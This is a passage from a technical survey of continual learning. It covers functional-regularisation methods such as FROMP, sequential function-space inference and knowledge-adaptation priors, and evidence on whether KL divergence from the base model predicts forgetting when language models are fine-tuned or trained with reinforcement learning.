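3. Store the chosen images with the mean and covariance of the outputs there, and discard the rest of the data.
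4. During later tasks, add the penalty KL(q(u)‖p_θ(u)) for each earlier task.

Here u is the outputs at the inducing points, q is the stored belief about them, and p_θ is a Gaussian centred on zero whose covariance comes from the current features. Suppose two stored images had outputs of +3 and −3. If new training made their features nearly identical, the kernel would imply nearly equal outputs, so the stored outputs would become very improbable under p_θ and the penalty would rise steeply. The penalty therefore keeps the features able to express the old answers.

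The algorithm preserves the old answers by recomputing each old head from the stored outputs. Suppose a feature of 2 and a head weight of 3 originally gave an output of 6, and later training raises the feature to 4. Reusing the old weight would now give 12, so the algorithm uses the stored output of 6 to compute a new weight of 1.5, which restores the old answer.

Careful selection matters most when memory is small. On Permuted MNIST, a test that uses scrambled digit images, ten chosen images per task gave an average accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 48.2% for ten random ones. With 200 images per task, the accuracies were 94.3% and 94.2%. The selection procedure never uses labels, but with ten images per task it consistently picked one example of each digit.

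The harder test was Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with one task per alphabet. With two stored images per character, the method reached 81.5%. Plain replay with the same memory scored 57.2%, EWC 67.3% and Learning without Forgetting 62.1%. Training a separate network for each alphabet, which rules out forgetting, gave 88.3%.

### Memorable examples

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) write in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* that functional regularisation should beat weight penalties but "rarely does so in practice". Earlier results support this. The output penalty of Benjamin and colleagues did not beat synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty. The method of Titsias and colleagues scored 97.8% on Split MNIST with 40 stored images per task, while synaptic intelligence scored 98.9% with none.

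Their tentative explanation is that earlier methods chose their anchors poorly or enforced the penalty badly. Benjamin and colleagues gave every stored example equal weight. Titsias and colleagues treated only the last layer as uncertain, although all the layers change during training, and their penalty does not directly pull the current outputs towards the old ones.

Pan and colleagues' method, FROMP, selects "memorable" examples by a score. For a two-class problem in which the network gives one class probability p, the score is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the highest scores go to images near the boundary between the classes, where a small change in the weights can change the predicted class. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data, with no search over subsets.

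At the end of a task, the algorithm stores the highest-scoring examples and estimates a variance for every weight in the network. Before the next task, it computes the old predictions m_old at the stored examples and a matrix K, which describes how uncertain those predictions are and how they vary together. It then minimises

N · L_new(θ) + (τ/2) · Σ (m_new − m_old)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m_new − m_old),

where N is the number of new training examples, L_new is their average loss, τ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over earlier tasks.

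The matrix penalises a given change more where the old prediction was more certain, and it takes account of correlations between examples. Suppose two stored images are near-duplicates whose predictions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both predictions rise by one unit, the matrix product is about 1.05, whereas a plain sum of squares would be 2. If one rises by a unit and the other falls by a unit, the product is 20, because the old predictions were so strongly correlated that opposite changes were very unlikely.

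The first task in Split CIFAR is the whole of CIFAR-10, and each of the five further tasks adds ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. With only ten stored examples per task, average accuracy was about 70% when the examples were memorable ones and about 45% when they were random. This difference shrank as more examples were stored.

### What uncertainty adds

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that an image is ambiguous, or that the network has not trained on anything like it. The old output is worth preserving only in the first case. A penalty that matches point predictions treats the two cases alike, whereas one that accounts for uncertainty can constrain the well-supported output tightly while allowing the other to change.

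Pan and colleagues tested how much K matters by replacing it with a matrix that treats all stored examples equally. With 200 random examples per task, accuracy on Permuted MNIST fell from 94.6% to 87.9%. With memorable examples, it fell only from 94.9% to 94.6% on Permuted MNIST and from 76.2% to 75.6% on Split CIFAR. Selecting examples carefully and accounting for uncertainty through K therefore seem to be partial substitutes.

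FROMP uses uncertainty to weight the penalty but does not train it. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, went further and gave every weight a trainable mean and variance. The belief about the function after one task becomes the starting belief, or prior, for the next. At each training step, the algorithm:

1. draws several sets of weights from the current distribution and measures their average fit to a batch of new data;
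2. computes the mean and variance of the old and new outputs at a sample of anchors, using the slope of each output with respect to each weight to convert variance in the weights into variance in the outputs;
3. updates the means and variances of the weights to improve the fit while keeping the two sets of outputs close.

In the simplified version that they use in practice, the penalty for one output at one anchor is the KL divergence between two bell curves, with the new one first:

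½ [ (m_new − m_old)²/v_old + v_new/v_old − 1 − ln(v_new/v_old) ].

If the mean moves by 0.2, the first term is 2 when the old variance was 0.01, but 0.02 when it was 1. The remaining terms penalise changes in the variance. A tenfold rise adds about 3.3 to the penalty, and a fall to a tenth adds about 0.7.

Rudner and colleagues prove that the two earlier objectives are close to special cases of their general one. FROMP's objective lacks the terms that train the variances, and it takes the old variances from an approximation around the trained weights. The objective of Titsias and colleagues is the special case in which only the last layer is uncertain, with an added penalty on that layer's weights.

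They also tested the method with no stored data, drawing the anchors from the new task's images as Li and Hoiem did. When the network was given the task at test time, accuracy on Split MNIST was 99.6%, as good as with stored images. On Permuted MNIST, accuracy fell from 95.8% with stored images to 84.1% without them, about the same as EWC. When the network had to choose among all ten digits in Split MNIST, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 20.2%, no better than with no protection. Storing one image per class raised it to 51%. New inputs can therefore be adequate anchors when the tasks look alike and each has its own head, but not when the network must also identify which task an image belongs to.

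### When the penalty equals retraining

For some simple models, a functional penalty can reproduce retraining on the old data exactly. Khan and Swaroop (2021) show this in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*. Their penalty combines an output term and a weight term:

K(w) = Σ ℓ(old prediction at x_i, current prediction at x_i) + (δ/2)‖w − w_old‖².

The sum runs over the old inputs, ℓ is the original loss with the old prediction in place of the correct label, and δ is the strength of the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in the original training.

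The proof covers generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, which apply a fixed final function to a weighted sum of fixed features. Write φ_i for the features of example i, y_i for its label and h_i(w) for the model's prediction. The gradient of the original loss is

Σ φ_i [h_i(w) − y_i] + δw.

Training stopped at w_old, where this gradient is zero. Subtracting its value at w_old therefore changes nothing, and leaves

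Σ φ_i [h_i(w) − h_i(w_old)] + δ(w − w_old).

The labels cancel, leaving exactly the gradient of K. A developer with the old inputs and the old model can therefore retrain as if the labels were still available. The weight term is needed because it accounts for the original weight decay.

The same calculation allows a developer to remove data. Suppose a model outputs a single number w for every input, and its two training answers were 2 and 7. With squared loss and δ = 1, the gradient is (w − 2) + (w − 7) + w = 3w − 9, so training ends at w = 3. The penalty has the same gradient, 3(w − 3). To remove the answer 7, the developer subtracts its loss from the penalty. The gradient becomes 3w − 9 − (w − 7) = 2w − 2, which gives w = 1. Training on the answer 2 alone also gives w = 1, because the gradient is then (w − 2) + w = 2w − 2.

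A penalty designed to preserve old behaviour can also remove the influence of a chosen example while protecting what the model learned from the others. To do this, the developer must still have that example and its label.

The result is exact only if the anchors include every old input. With fewer anchors, the error in the gradient is the sum, over the omitted inputs, of φ_i times the change in prediction. An omitted input adds no error if its prediction stays the same. Since nobody knows in advance which predictions will change, Khan and Swaroop keep the inputs whose predictions are most sensitive, which for two classes means those with the highest p(1 − p). This is the same rule as FROMP's, derived differently. The anchors need not be real examples, because the penalty uses no labels, and in theory a small set of artificial inputs can sometimes reproduce the gradient exactly.

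The proof does not hold for neural networks, because their features change during training, but the approximation can still be good. In a two-class test on handwritten digits, Khan and Swaroop came close to full retraining with 2–5% of the old data, and did better than replay with the same memory.

A limited memory also loses information if it keeps only some examples' contributions and discards the rest. *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning* (Scannell, Mereu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a sparse function-space representation. The method converts a trained network into a Gaussian process, computes how much each training example contributes to its predictions and certainty, and projects these contributions onto a small set of inducing points. The stored points therefore summarise the whole data set, and the representation can incorporate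 new data without retraining the network.

### How the results compare

The table gives average final accuracies on three benchmarks where the network is either told which task an input belongs to or does not need to know. The functional methods stored 40 examples per task for Split MNIST and 200 per task for each of the other two benchmarks, while the weight penalties stored none. Improved variational continual learning is a weight penalty that, like the method of Rudner and colleagues, keeps a mean and variance for every weight.

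| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.1% | 84% | 71.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.9% | 86% | 73.5% |
| Improved variational continual learning | 98.4% | 93% | – |
| Titsias and colleagues | 97.8% | 94.3% | – |
| Pan and colleagues (FROMP) | 99.0% | 94.9% | 76.2% |
| Rudner and colleagues | 99.5% | 95.8% | 77.6% |
| Hao, Zhu and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Monte Carlo Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning* | – | – | 73.2% |
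| Separate network for each task | – | – | 73.6% |
| Joint training | – | – | 78.1% |

By 2022, functional methods had outperformed weight penalties on these benchmarks, and on Split CIFAR they had come within a percentage point of joint training. The comparison with EWC on Split MNIST deserves little trust. Later papers copied EWC's 63.1% from an earlier one, and that version of EWC was probably badly tuned, since Van de Ven and colleagues obtained 84% on the same benchmark with no protection against forgetting. Functional methods beat synaptic intelligence on Split MNIST by less than a percentage point.

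The Split CIFAR results are more informative because Pan and colleagues also report transfer. FROMP's backward transfer was −2.6 points and EWC's was −2.3, so the two forgot about equally. But FROMP did 6.1 points better on new tasks than a fresh network trained on each task alone, while EWC did only 0.2 points better. Almost all of FROMP's 4.6-point lead in final accuracy therefore came from learning new tasks better (plasticity) rather than from forgetting less (stability). This fits the idea that an output penalty leaves the weights freer to move.

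Hao and colleagues designed the most recent of these methods, from 2025, mainly to reduce computation. Rudner and colleagues' method must compute the slope of each output with respect to every weight. Hao and colleagues instead draw 30 sets of weights from the old model and 30 from the new one. They run the anchors through all of them, fit a simple distribution to each model's outputs and penalise the distance between the two distributions. Training was faster and used less graphics memory than with Rudner and colleagues' method.

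Accuracy did not clearly improve. On Split MNIST with all ten digits as possible answers and 40 stored images per task, the best version scored 84.9%, against 84.5% for Rudner and colleagues, 75.2% for FROMP and 20.0% for a variant of EWC. With 200 images it scored 93.2%, against 92.9% for Rudner and colleagues. Both of its leads over their method are smaller than the reported errors. Hao and colleagues tried four distance measures and many penalty strengths and reported the best result for each measure, which favours their method.

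On Split CIFAR, the 2025 method did worse than both FROMP and the method of Rudner and colleagues, and slightly worse than training a separate network for each task. Its backward transfer was −8.4 points. Together with the final accuracy, this implies an average accuracy of about 80% just after learning each task, compared with about 78% for FROMP, so the network learned well but forgot much more. Hao and colleagues suspect that a small number of samples cannot capture the output distribution of a larger network. They took their baselines from earlier papers, including the one by Scannell and colleagues, but did not compare against that paper's own method.

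Baselines copied from other papers can mislead in either direction. Rudner and colleagues report 35.3% for FROMP on the ten-digit version of Split MNIST, while Hao and colleagues list 75.2% with 40 images per task and 89.5% with 200. If Hao and colleagues' figures are right, the method of Rudner and colleagues beats FROMP by about 3 points with 200 images per task, rather than nearly 58. Rudner and colleagues also scored 83.3% on Omniglot with two images per character. When they ran the original code of Titsias and colleagues, they could not reproduce its published score of 81.5%, so they compared their result with the published figure.

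### What the anchors cost

Storing the inputs takes little memory in these experiments. Two hundred images are 0.4% of the first Split CIFAR task and 4% of each later one. But a method that stores a fixed number per task needs more space with every task, and Titsias and colleagues also store a covariance matrix for each one. Dark Experience Replay has a buffer of fixed size, so each period of the stream gets a smaller share as training continues.

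Computation is the larger burden. Learning without Forgetting is only slightly slower than fine-tuning, because the new images pass through the shared layers once for both the new task and the old ones. FROMP computes the slopes for every stored example at every step. With M examples per task, P weights and t tasks, the extra work per step is proportional to M × P × t. Once per task, FROMP must also invert matrices, which takes time that grows with the cube of M. Dark Experience Replay took about 2.5 hours on Split CIFAR-10, while a more elaborate replay method took 300 hours.

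When data is private, whether any examples are stored matters more than how many. A hospital that must delete its patients' scans cannot keep 200 of them as anchors. Learning without Forgetting and EWC avoid storing old examples, and artificial inputs might too, but Rudner and colleagues' results without stored data show that substitute anchors can fail badly.

Most of these methods also need to know when one task ends, and Titsias and colleagues offer a way to detect this. Before training on each batch, they compare the Gaussian process's current distribution over the outputs with its original one. If the two are close, the inputs are unfamiliar, and they use a statistical test to decide whether a new task has begun. With one fixed threshold, the test found every boundary in Split MNIST without a false alarm. On Omniglot it found 75% of the boundaries, and 29% of its alarms were false.

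This test detects new kinds of input but not new answers to familiar questions. When Kazakhstan renamed its capital, the question stayed the same, so the test would have missed the change. Dark Experience Replay does not need such a test, but its buffer could then hold the same question with some stored outputs favouring "Nur-Sultan" and others favouring "Astana". The result would again be a compromise between the two names, unless something removed the outdated entries.

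## Whether distance from the earlier model predicts forgetting in language models

Two hundred stored images can represent an old digit-recognition task, but a sample of that size can't cover everything a language model can do, so developers have trouble measuring what such a model forgets when they train it further. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim that forgetting can be predicted from the new task alone. According to their "empirical forgetting law", the KL divergence between the original (base) model and the trained one, averaged over the new task's inputs, predicts how much the model has forgotten, whatever the training method.

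This would be convenient, because the developer always has those inputs. It is also surprising, because Li and Hoiem found that holding a network's old outputs steady on a new task's images protected the old task poorly when the new images looked very different from the old ones.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The claim came from a comparison of two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same question. Correct replies scored 1 and all others 0. They included no explicit penalty for departing from the base model,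 so any tendency to stay close to it had to come from the training method.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in a simulator. For the supervised runs in mathematics and chemistry, stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) wrote the example answers. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction-following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

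A single run can look good or bad because of its learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between new-task and old-task scores that each method reached. With reinforcement learning, new-task scores rose while old scores hardly moved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores but lost old abilities, most steeply in mathematics. On the chemistry task, larger supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off.

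### A toy task with many right answers

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute called ParityMNIST. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and outputs one of the ten digits, which counts as correct if both digits are even or both are odd. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions therefore achieve perfect accuracy, just as many different replies can solve a mathematics problem.

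They first trained a three-layer network on 500 ParityMNIST images and 500 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They then trained it further on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any answer of the right parity. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

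When they plotted forgetting against KL on the toy task, the points from all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models. They attribute the extra scatter in the language models to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, which is plausible but untested. The next table gives the toy-task fits for KL and the alternative measures, with all output distances measured on the new task.

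| What changed between the base and trained networks | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs: KL, base model first | 0.96 |
| Outputs: KL, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Outputs: total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Outputs: Euclidean distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights: squared change weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights: spectral norm (the most the change can stretch any input) | 0.58 |
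| Weights: summed absolute change | 0.34 |
| Internal activations: Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Internal activations: summed absolute change | 0.52 |

KL and forgetting both tend to grow during training, so some correlation between them is inevitable. But the weights also move further during training, and their movement predicts forgetting much less well. Even the Fisher-weighted distance, which is essentially what EWC penalises, scores only 0.58.

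Another candidate predictor of forgetting was the number of weights that change, since earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning alters only a few. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to training in a low-precision number format, which rounded away very small updates. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

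### Choosing labels to minimise KL

A correlation cannot show that KL causes forgetting, so the researchers also varied KL deliberately. Suppose a base model gives three replies to a question, two of them correct. Each trained model below always answers correctly, but their distances from the base model differ.

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL, trained model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
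| Base | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Trained to say only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Trained to say only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Base with C removed and the rest rescaled | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.51 |

The last model is as close to the base model as a model with perfect accuracy can be. Its distance is −ln 0.6, where 0.6 is the base model's chance of a correct reply.

For ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues computed this closest distribution for every image and drew training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement learning did. In another test, a network trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network matched its teacher's trade-off. In this task, then, supervised training with the right labels protects earlier abilities at least as well as reinforcement learning. The oracle test doesn't fully isolate the effect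 of KL, because labels that agree with the base model probably also require smaller changes in the weights and activations.

Their definition of the oracle puts the base model first in the KL divergence. Read literally, this makes the distance infinite whenever the base model gives any probability to a wrong label, because the oracle gives that label none. If the wrong labels are left out, both orders give the same rescaled distribution and therefore the same oracle labels.

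### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies and makes wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | Learns from correct replies only | Learns from wrong replies too |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
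| Replies from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row retained old abilities similarly well and changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, for the same new-task accuracy. The two in the bottom row forgot more. The difference came from on-policy training, which means training on outputs sampled from the current model.

A theorem in the same paper offers an explanation. It treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over replies, and breaks reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 into two alternating steps:

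1. Sample replies from the current policy and keep only the correct ones. Among all distributions that are always correct, the result q is the one with the smallest KL(q‖current policy).
2. Fit the policy to q by minimising KL(q‖policy). A policy-gradient update, the kind used in reinforcement learning, takes one step in this direction.

In the three-reply example, the first step gives A a probability of 0.67 and B a probability of 0.33. If the second step fits this exactly, training ends there, at the closest correct policy. More generally, the theorem states that the process converges to

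π† = the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among all representable policies that are always correct,

where π₀ is the base model.

The proof requires a finite set of replies and policies that form an exponential family. Each fit must also be exact, or the errors must have a finite sum. Neural networks do not generally form such a family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the conditions also conflict if taken strictly, because every policy in the family must give every reply some probability, but a policy that is always correct gives wrong replies none. A real model can only approach perfect correctness.

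The theorem's requirement for exact fits also matters. One ordinary gradient step on the three logits changes each logit in proportion to the reply's probability times (its reward minus the average reward of 0.6). That gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for B and 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24 for C. A's logit rises more than B's, so A becomes more than twice as likely as B, whereas the closest policy keeps the ratio at exactly two. The theorem gives a good reason to expect training to tend towards nearby solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the nearest.

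It also minimises KL(trained ‖ base), while the best predictor of forgetting is KL(base ‖ trained). These two divergences can rank policies in opposite orders. In this invented example, all three replies are correct.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL, base first | KL, trained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost drops B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Adopts C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

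The policy that almost drops B is closer to the base by the theorem's measure, but the policy that adopts C is closer by the forgetting law's measure, and so should forget less. This mismatch mattered little in the toy task, where the two measures had R² values of 0.93 and 0.96. It could matter more in a language model that learns to solve problems in one way and stops producing the alternatives.

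### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Independent experiments support the general pattern but find a looser relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that GRPO moved less in KL and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and data sets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for only about 27% of the variation. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because KL was estimated from just 100 examples and noise in the estimates weakens the correlation. *GFT* (2026) reports that, on a small mathematics model, methods ranked in the same order by distance from the base model and by forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning moved furthest and forgot most, while GRPO moved and forgot little. This is weak evidence because so few methods were compared.

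An experiment in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite result. It used the same Qwen model and also trained it on science questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than the supervised one, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the base model.

They suggest that forgetting follows damage to the model's internal circuits instead. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that move information between words. The circuit they identified in the base model used 297 heads. The reinforcement-learned model retained about 68% of those heads in its circuit, compared with 52% in the supervised model. This is an exception to the rule that greater distance means more forgetting, but it comes from one model, and the two versions are not independent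 because reinforcement learning started from the supervised model rather than the base. They also measured KL on old tasks, so the result doesn't directly test the new-task version of the law.

### Learning from new documents

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score replies, which news articles don't provide. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested whether KL predicts forgetting when a model learns from such documents. They used KUP, a collection of 5,000 synthetic news passages that change facts about the world, and BioASQ, a collection of biomedical documents. They trained each model with several methods, measured its KL from the starting model on the training documents, and correlated this with the decline in two skills.

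| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss in following instructions | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation rests on only six points, so the negative values are weak evidence against the law. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. BioASQ also tended to cause less forgetting than KUP, which left less variation to predict. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge the small samples. They found no strong relationship in a realistic setting, but their result can't establish that the relationship is absent or reversed.

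KL may nevertheless be a poorer predictor of forgetting on KUP, where the new documents contradict what the model knows. Part of the KL on such data comes from the corrections the model is meant to learn. If training replaces a confident "Nur-Sultan" with "Astana", the KL for that question is large, and all of it comes from the intended change. A method that learns more corrections will have a larger KL even if it damages nothing else.

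A developer also can't tell from a single KL value which skills will suffer. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction-following, mathematics and coding, the skills that had improved most during post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Across skills, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models, and 0.56 for a fourth.

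Their own method, DiSC, makes KL the main objective. A frozen copy of the model is given the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training learns to match those predictions without the start. Suppose an article opens by reporting that Kazakhstan's capital is now called Astana, and the next sentence mentions a meeting in the capital. The frozen copy will give the new name a high probability there, and the other model learns to do the same without the opening. Because the target comes from the model's own predictions, matching it requires less change than training on the raw text would.

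With Qwen 2.5 7B on KUP, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 15% to 41% but lowered scores by 15 points in instruction following and 25 in mathematics. When Padmanabhan and colleagues chose learning rates that limited such losses to about 5 points, DiSC reached 44% accuracy on the new facts and ordinary fine-tuning reached 36%. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning was less reliable. It reduced the loss in mathematics from 13 points to 1 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but increased the loss in instruction following from 17 points to 20 on Llama.

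### Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

Tests on well-known data can make forgetting look mild, because the model may already have been trained on similar data. To reduce this risk, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, built a benchmark called MRCL. It has five visual reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, shortest paths through a grid, mathematics, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the base model scored poorly and assigned low probability to the correct answers. They then trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text, on the five tasks in sequence.

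The table shows average accuracies for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and the last row shows the paper's own method. The final column can be calculated from the other two.

| Method | Just after learning each task | At the end | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on new-task data | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
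| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 |

The model clearly forgets under reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the path-finding task was 46% after GRPO training and fell to 11% after it learned the next task. Supervised fine-tuning caused about twice as much forgetting overall, but the comparison is not quite fair because the supervised runs trained on bare answers, while the reinforcement learning runs let the model reason before answering.

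The usual KL penalty appeared to reduce forgetting in Luo and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it fails to. With the penalty, backward transfer improved by about 5 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and about 6 on the 2-billion one. The penalty also slowed learning, which on the smaller model outweighed the benefit and left final accuracy 2 points lower. Luo and colleagues also write that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's retention partly to such a penalty, but the experiments in *RL's Razor* that showed less forgetting did not use one.

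### A bound that needs old-task data

Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty looks in the wrong place, because forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task satisfies

drop ≤ B √(H · D / 2).

B is the range of the reward, and H is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply. D is the average KL per token, with the old model first, measured on old questions and partial replies written by the old model. The proof has three steps:

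1. If two policies differ by a total variation of V on some question, their average rewards can differ by at most B × V.
2. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, V is at most the square root of half the KL between their complete replies.
3. The KL between complete replies is the sum of the KLs at each token, which averages H × D over the old questions.

Suppose the reward ranges from 0 to 1 and replies have up to 1,000 tokens. A KL of 0.00001 per token allows a drop of √(500 × 0.00001), or about 0.07. At 0.002 per token the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway. To guarantee a drop of at most 0.01, the KL per token must stay below 0.0000002. The bound is far more useful for a one-token answer, where a KL of 0.002 allows a drop of only 0.03.

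The bound explains why old-task KL is the right quantity to control, but for long replies it is too loose to predict how much a model will forget. A small KL rules out serious forgetting, but a large one may be harmless, for instance when the model has only changed its wording. The exception that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the bound.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also relates forgetting to KL on old prompts, but considers one small update at a time. To leading order, it bounds the rise in old-task loss by a constant times this KL. Like the link Störk found between output change and forgetting, this bound can hold only where the model has already fitted the old task.

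### Continual Policy Optimization

Old questions are often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues needed a substitute for old-task KL. They start from the same Fisher approximation that underlies EWC, but avoid computing the Fisher information. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization or CPO, takes a cheap guess at which weights matter:

1. Train on the first task as usual.
2. In each block of weights, mark those that moved furthest during that task (the top 2.5% in the two larger models and 10% in the smallest).
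3. On the next task, add a penalty proportional to the average absolute movement of the marked weights away from their latest saved values.
4. After each task, mark the weights that moved furthest during it as well, and keep all earlier marks.

The guess has some theoretical basis, because a policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to the reward signal times the sensitivity that the Fisher information measures, so sensitive weights should move more. But the total movement also depends on how consistent the direction of the updates is. Over 600 updates of equal size, a weight moves 600 times the size of one update if they all have the same direction, but typically only about 24 times if their directions are random. A less sensitive weight with consistent updates can therefore move further than a more sensitive one.

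CPO had the best final accuracy at all three model sizes. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it also raised the average score on eleven outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 64.3%, while GSPO lowered it to 50.9%. CPO's backward transfer was about −2 points on the 8-billion-parameter model but about −14 on the 2-billion-parameter model. The latter was no better than plain GRPO's, although CPO learned the tasks much better initially.

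The derivation explains only part of this success. Marking random weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly above GSPO's 55.9%, so the choice of weights matters. But the Fisher approximation leads to a penalty on squared movement, which gave only 57.4%. Penalising absolute movement instead, which holds most of the marked weights almost still, raised accuracy to 67.3%. CPO also had a lower KL on old tasks than GSPO, as the theory predicts.

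### Later tests on single tasks

The most recent test of these ideas produced less favourable results for reinforcement learning and mixed results for CPO. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL on three of the MRCL tasks, one at a time, and measured both the average and the worst result on ten outside benchmarks. After GRPO training on medical images, the 2-billion-parameter model lost 67% of its original accuracy at counting objects in pictures. Reasoning scores improved in some of the same runs, so the average hid this loss. Four text-only models forgot much less.

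They adapted CPO by dividing each run into three stages. On the path-finding task with the smallest model, its worst loss was 23%, the smallest among the existing methods that learned the task well. With the largest model, it lost up to 65% on one benchmark and did worse than plain GRPO on two of the three tasks. CPO was designed for a sequence of tasks, so this test falls outside its original purpose, but it shows that protecting the weights that moved most does not reliably prevent forgetting.

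Kumar and colleagues also ran a version of the toy experiment in which the network had seen only clothing before reinforcement learning began. Shenfeld and colleagues had first trained theirs on both clothing and ParityMNIST. With the change, accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. On-policy training offers little protection when the model has no sensible earlier behaviour on the new task to stay close to.

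Their remedy, content-free anchoring, compares the current and base models on sequences of random tokens. On Qwen3-VL, 1,280 such sequences kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1% across all nine combinations of task and model size. With a KL penalty on the new task's prompts, the loss reached 36%. Random tokens are neither new-task nor old-task data, so useful anchors evidently need not resemble the behaviour they protect, as long as they respond to the same changes in the weights. However, according to their theory, random anchors cannot prevent interference with old abilities that depend on the same features as the new task, and protecting those abilities requires real examples.

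### Which findings conflict

Luo and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues refute the idea that reinforcement learning generally causes little forgetting, but not the claim that KL predicts forgetting, because neither group reports how forgetting varied with new-task KL across many runs. The forgetting law even gives a reason to expect their results, since even the closest solution is far from a base model that almost never succeeds. The smallest KL that perfect accuracy allows is −ln p, where p is the base model's chance of a correct reply, which is 0.51 when p is 60%. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model started at 1.65% on path-finding, and if that was also its chance of sampling a correct reply, perfect accuracy would require a KL of at least 4.1 on average.

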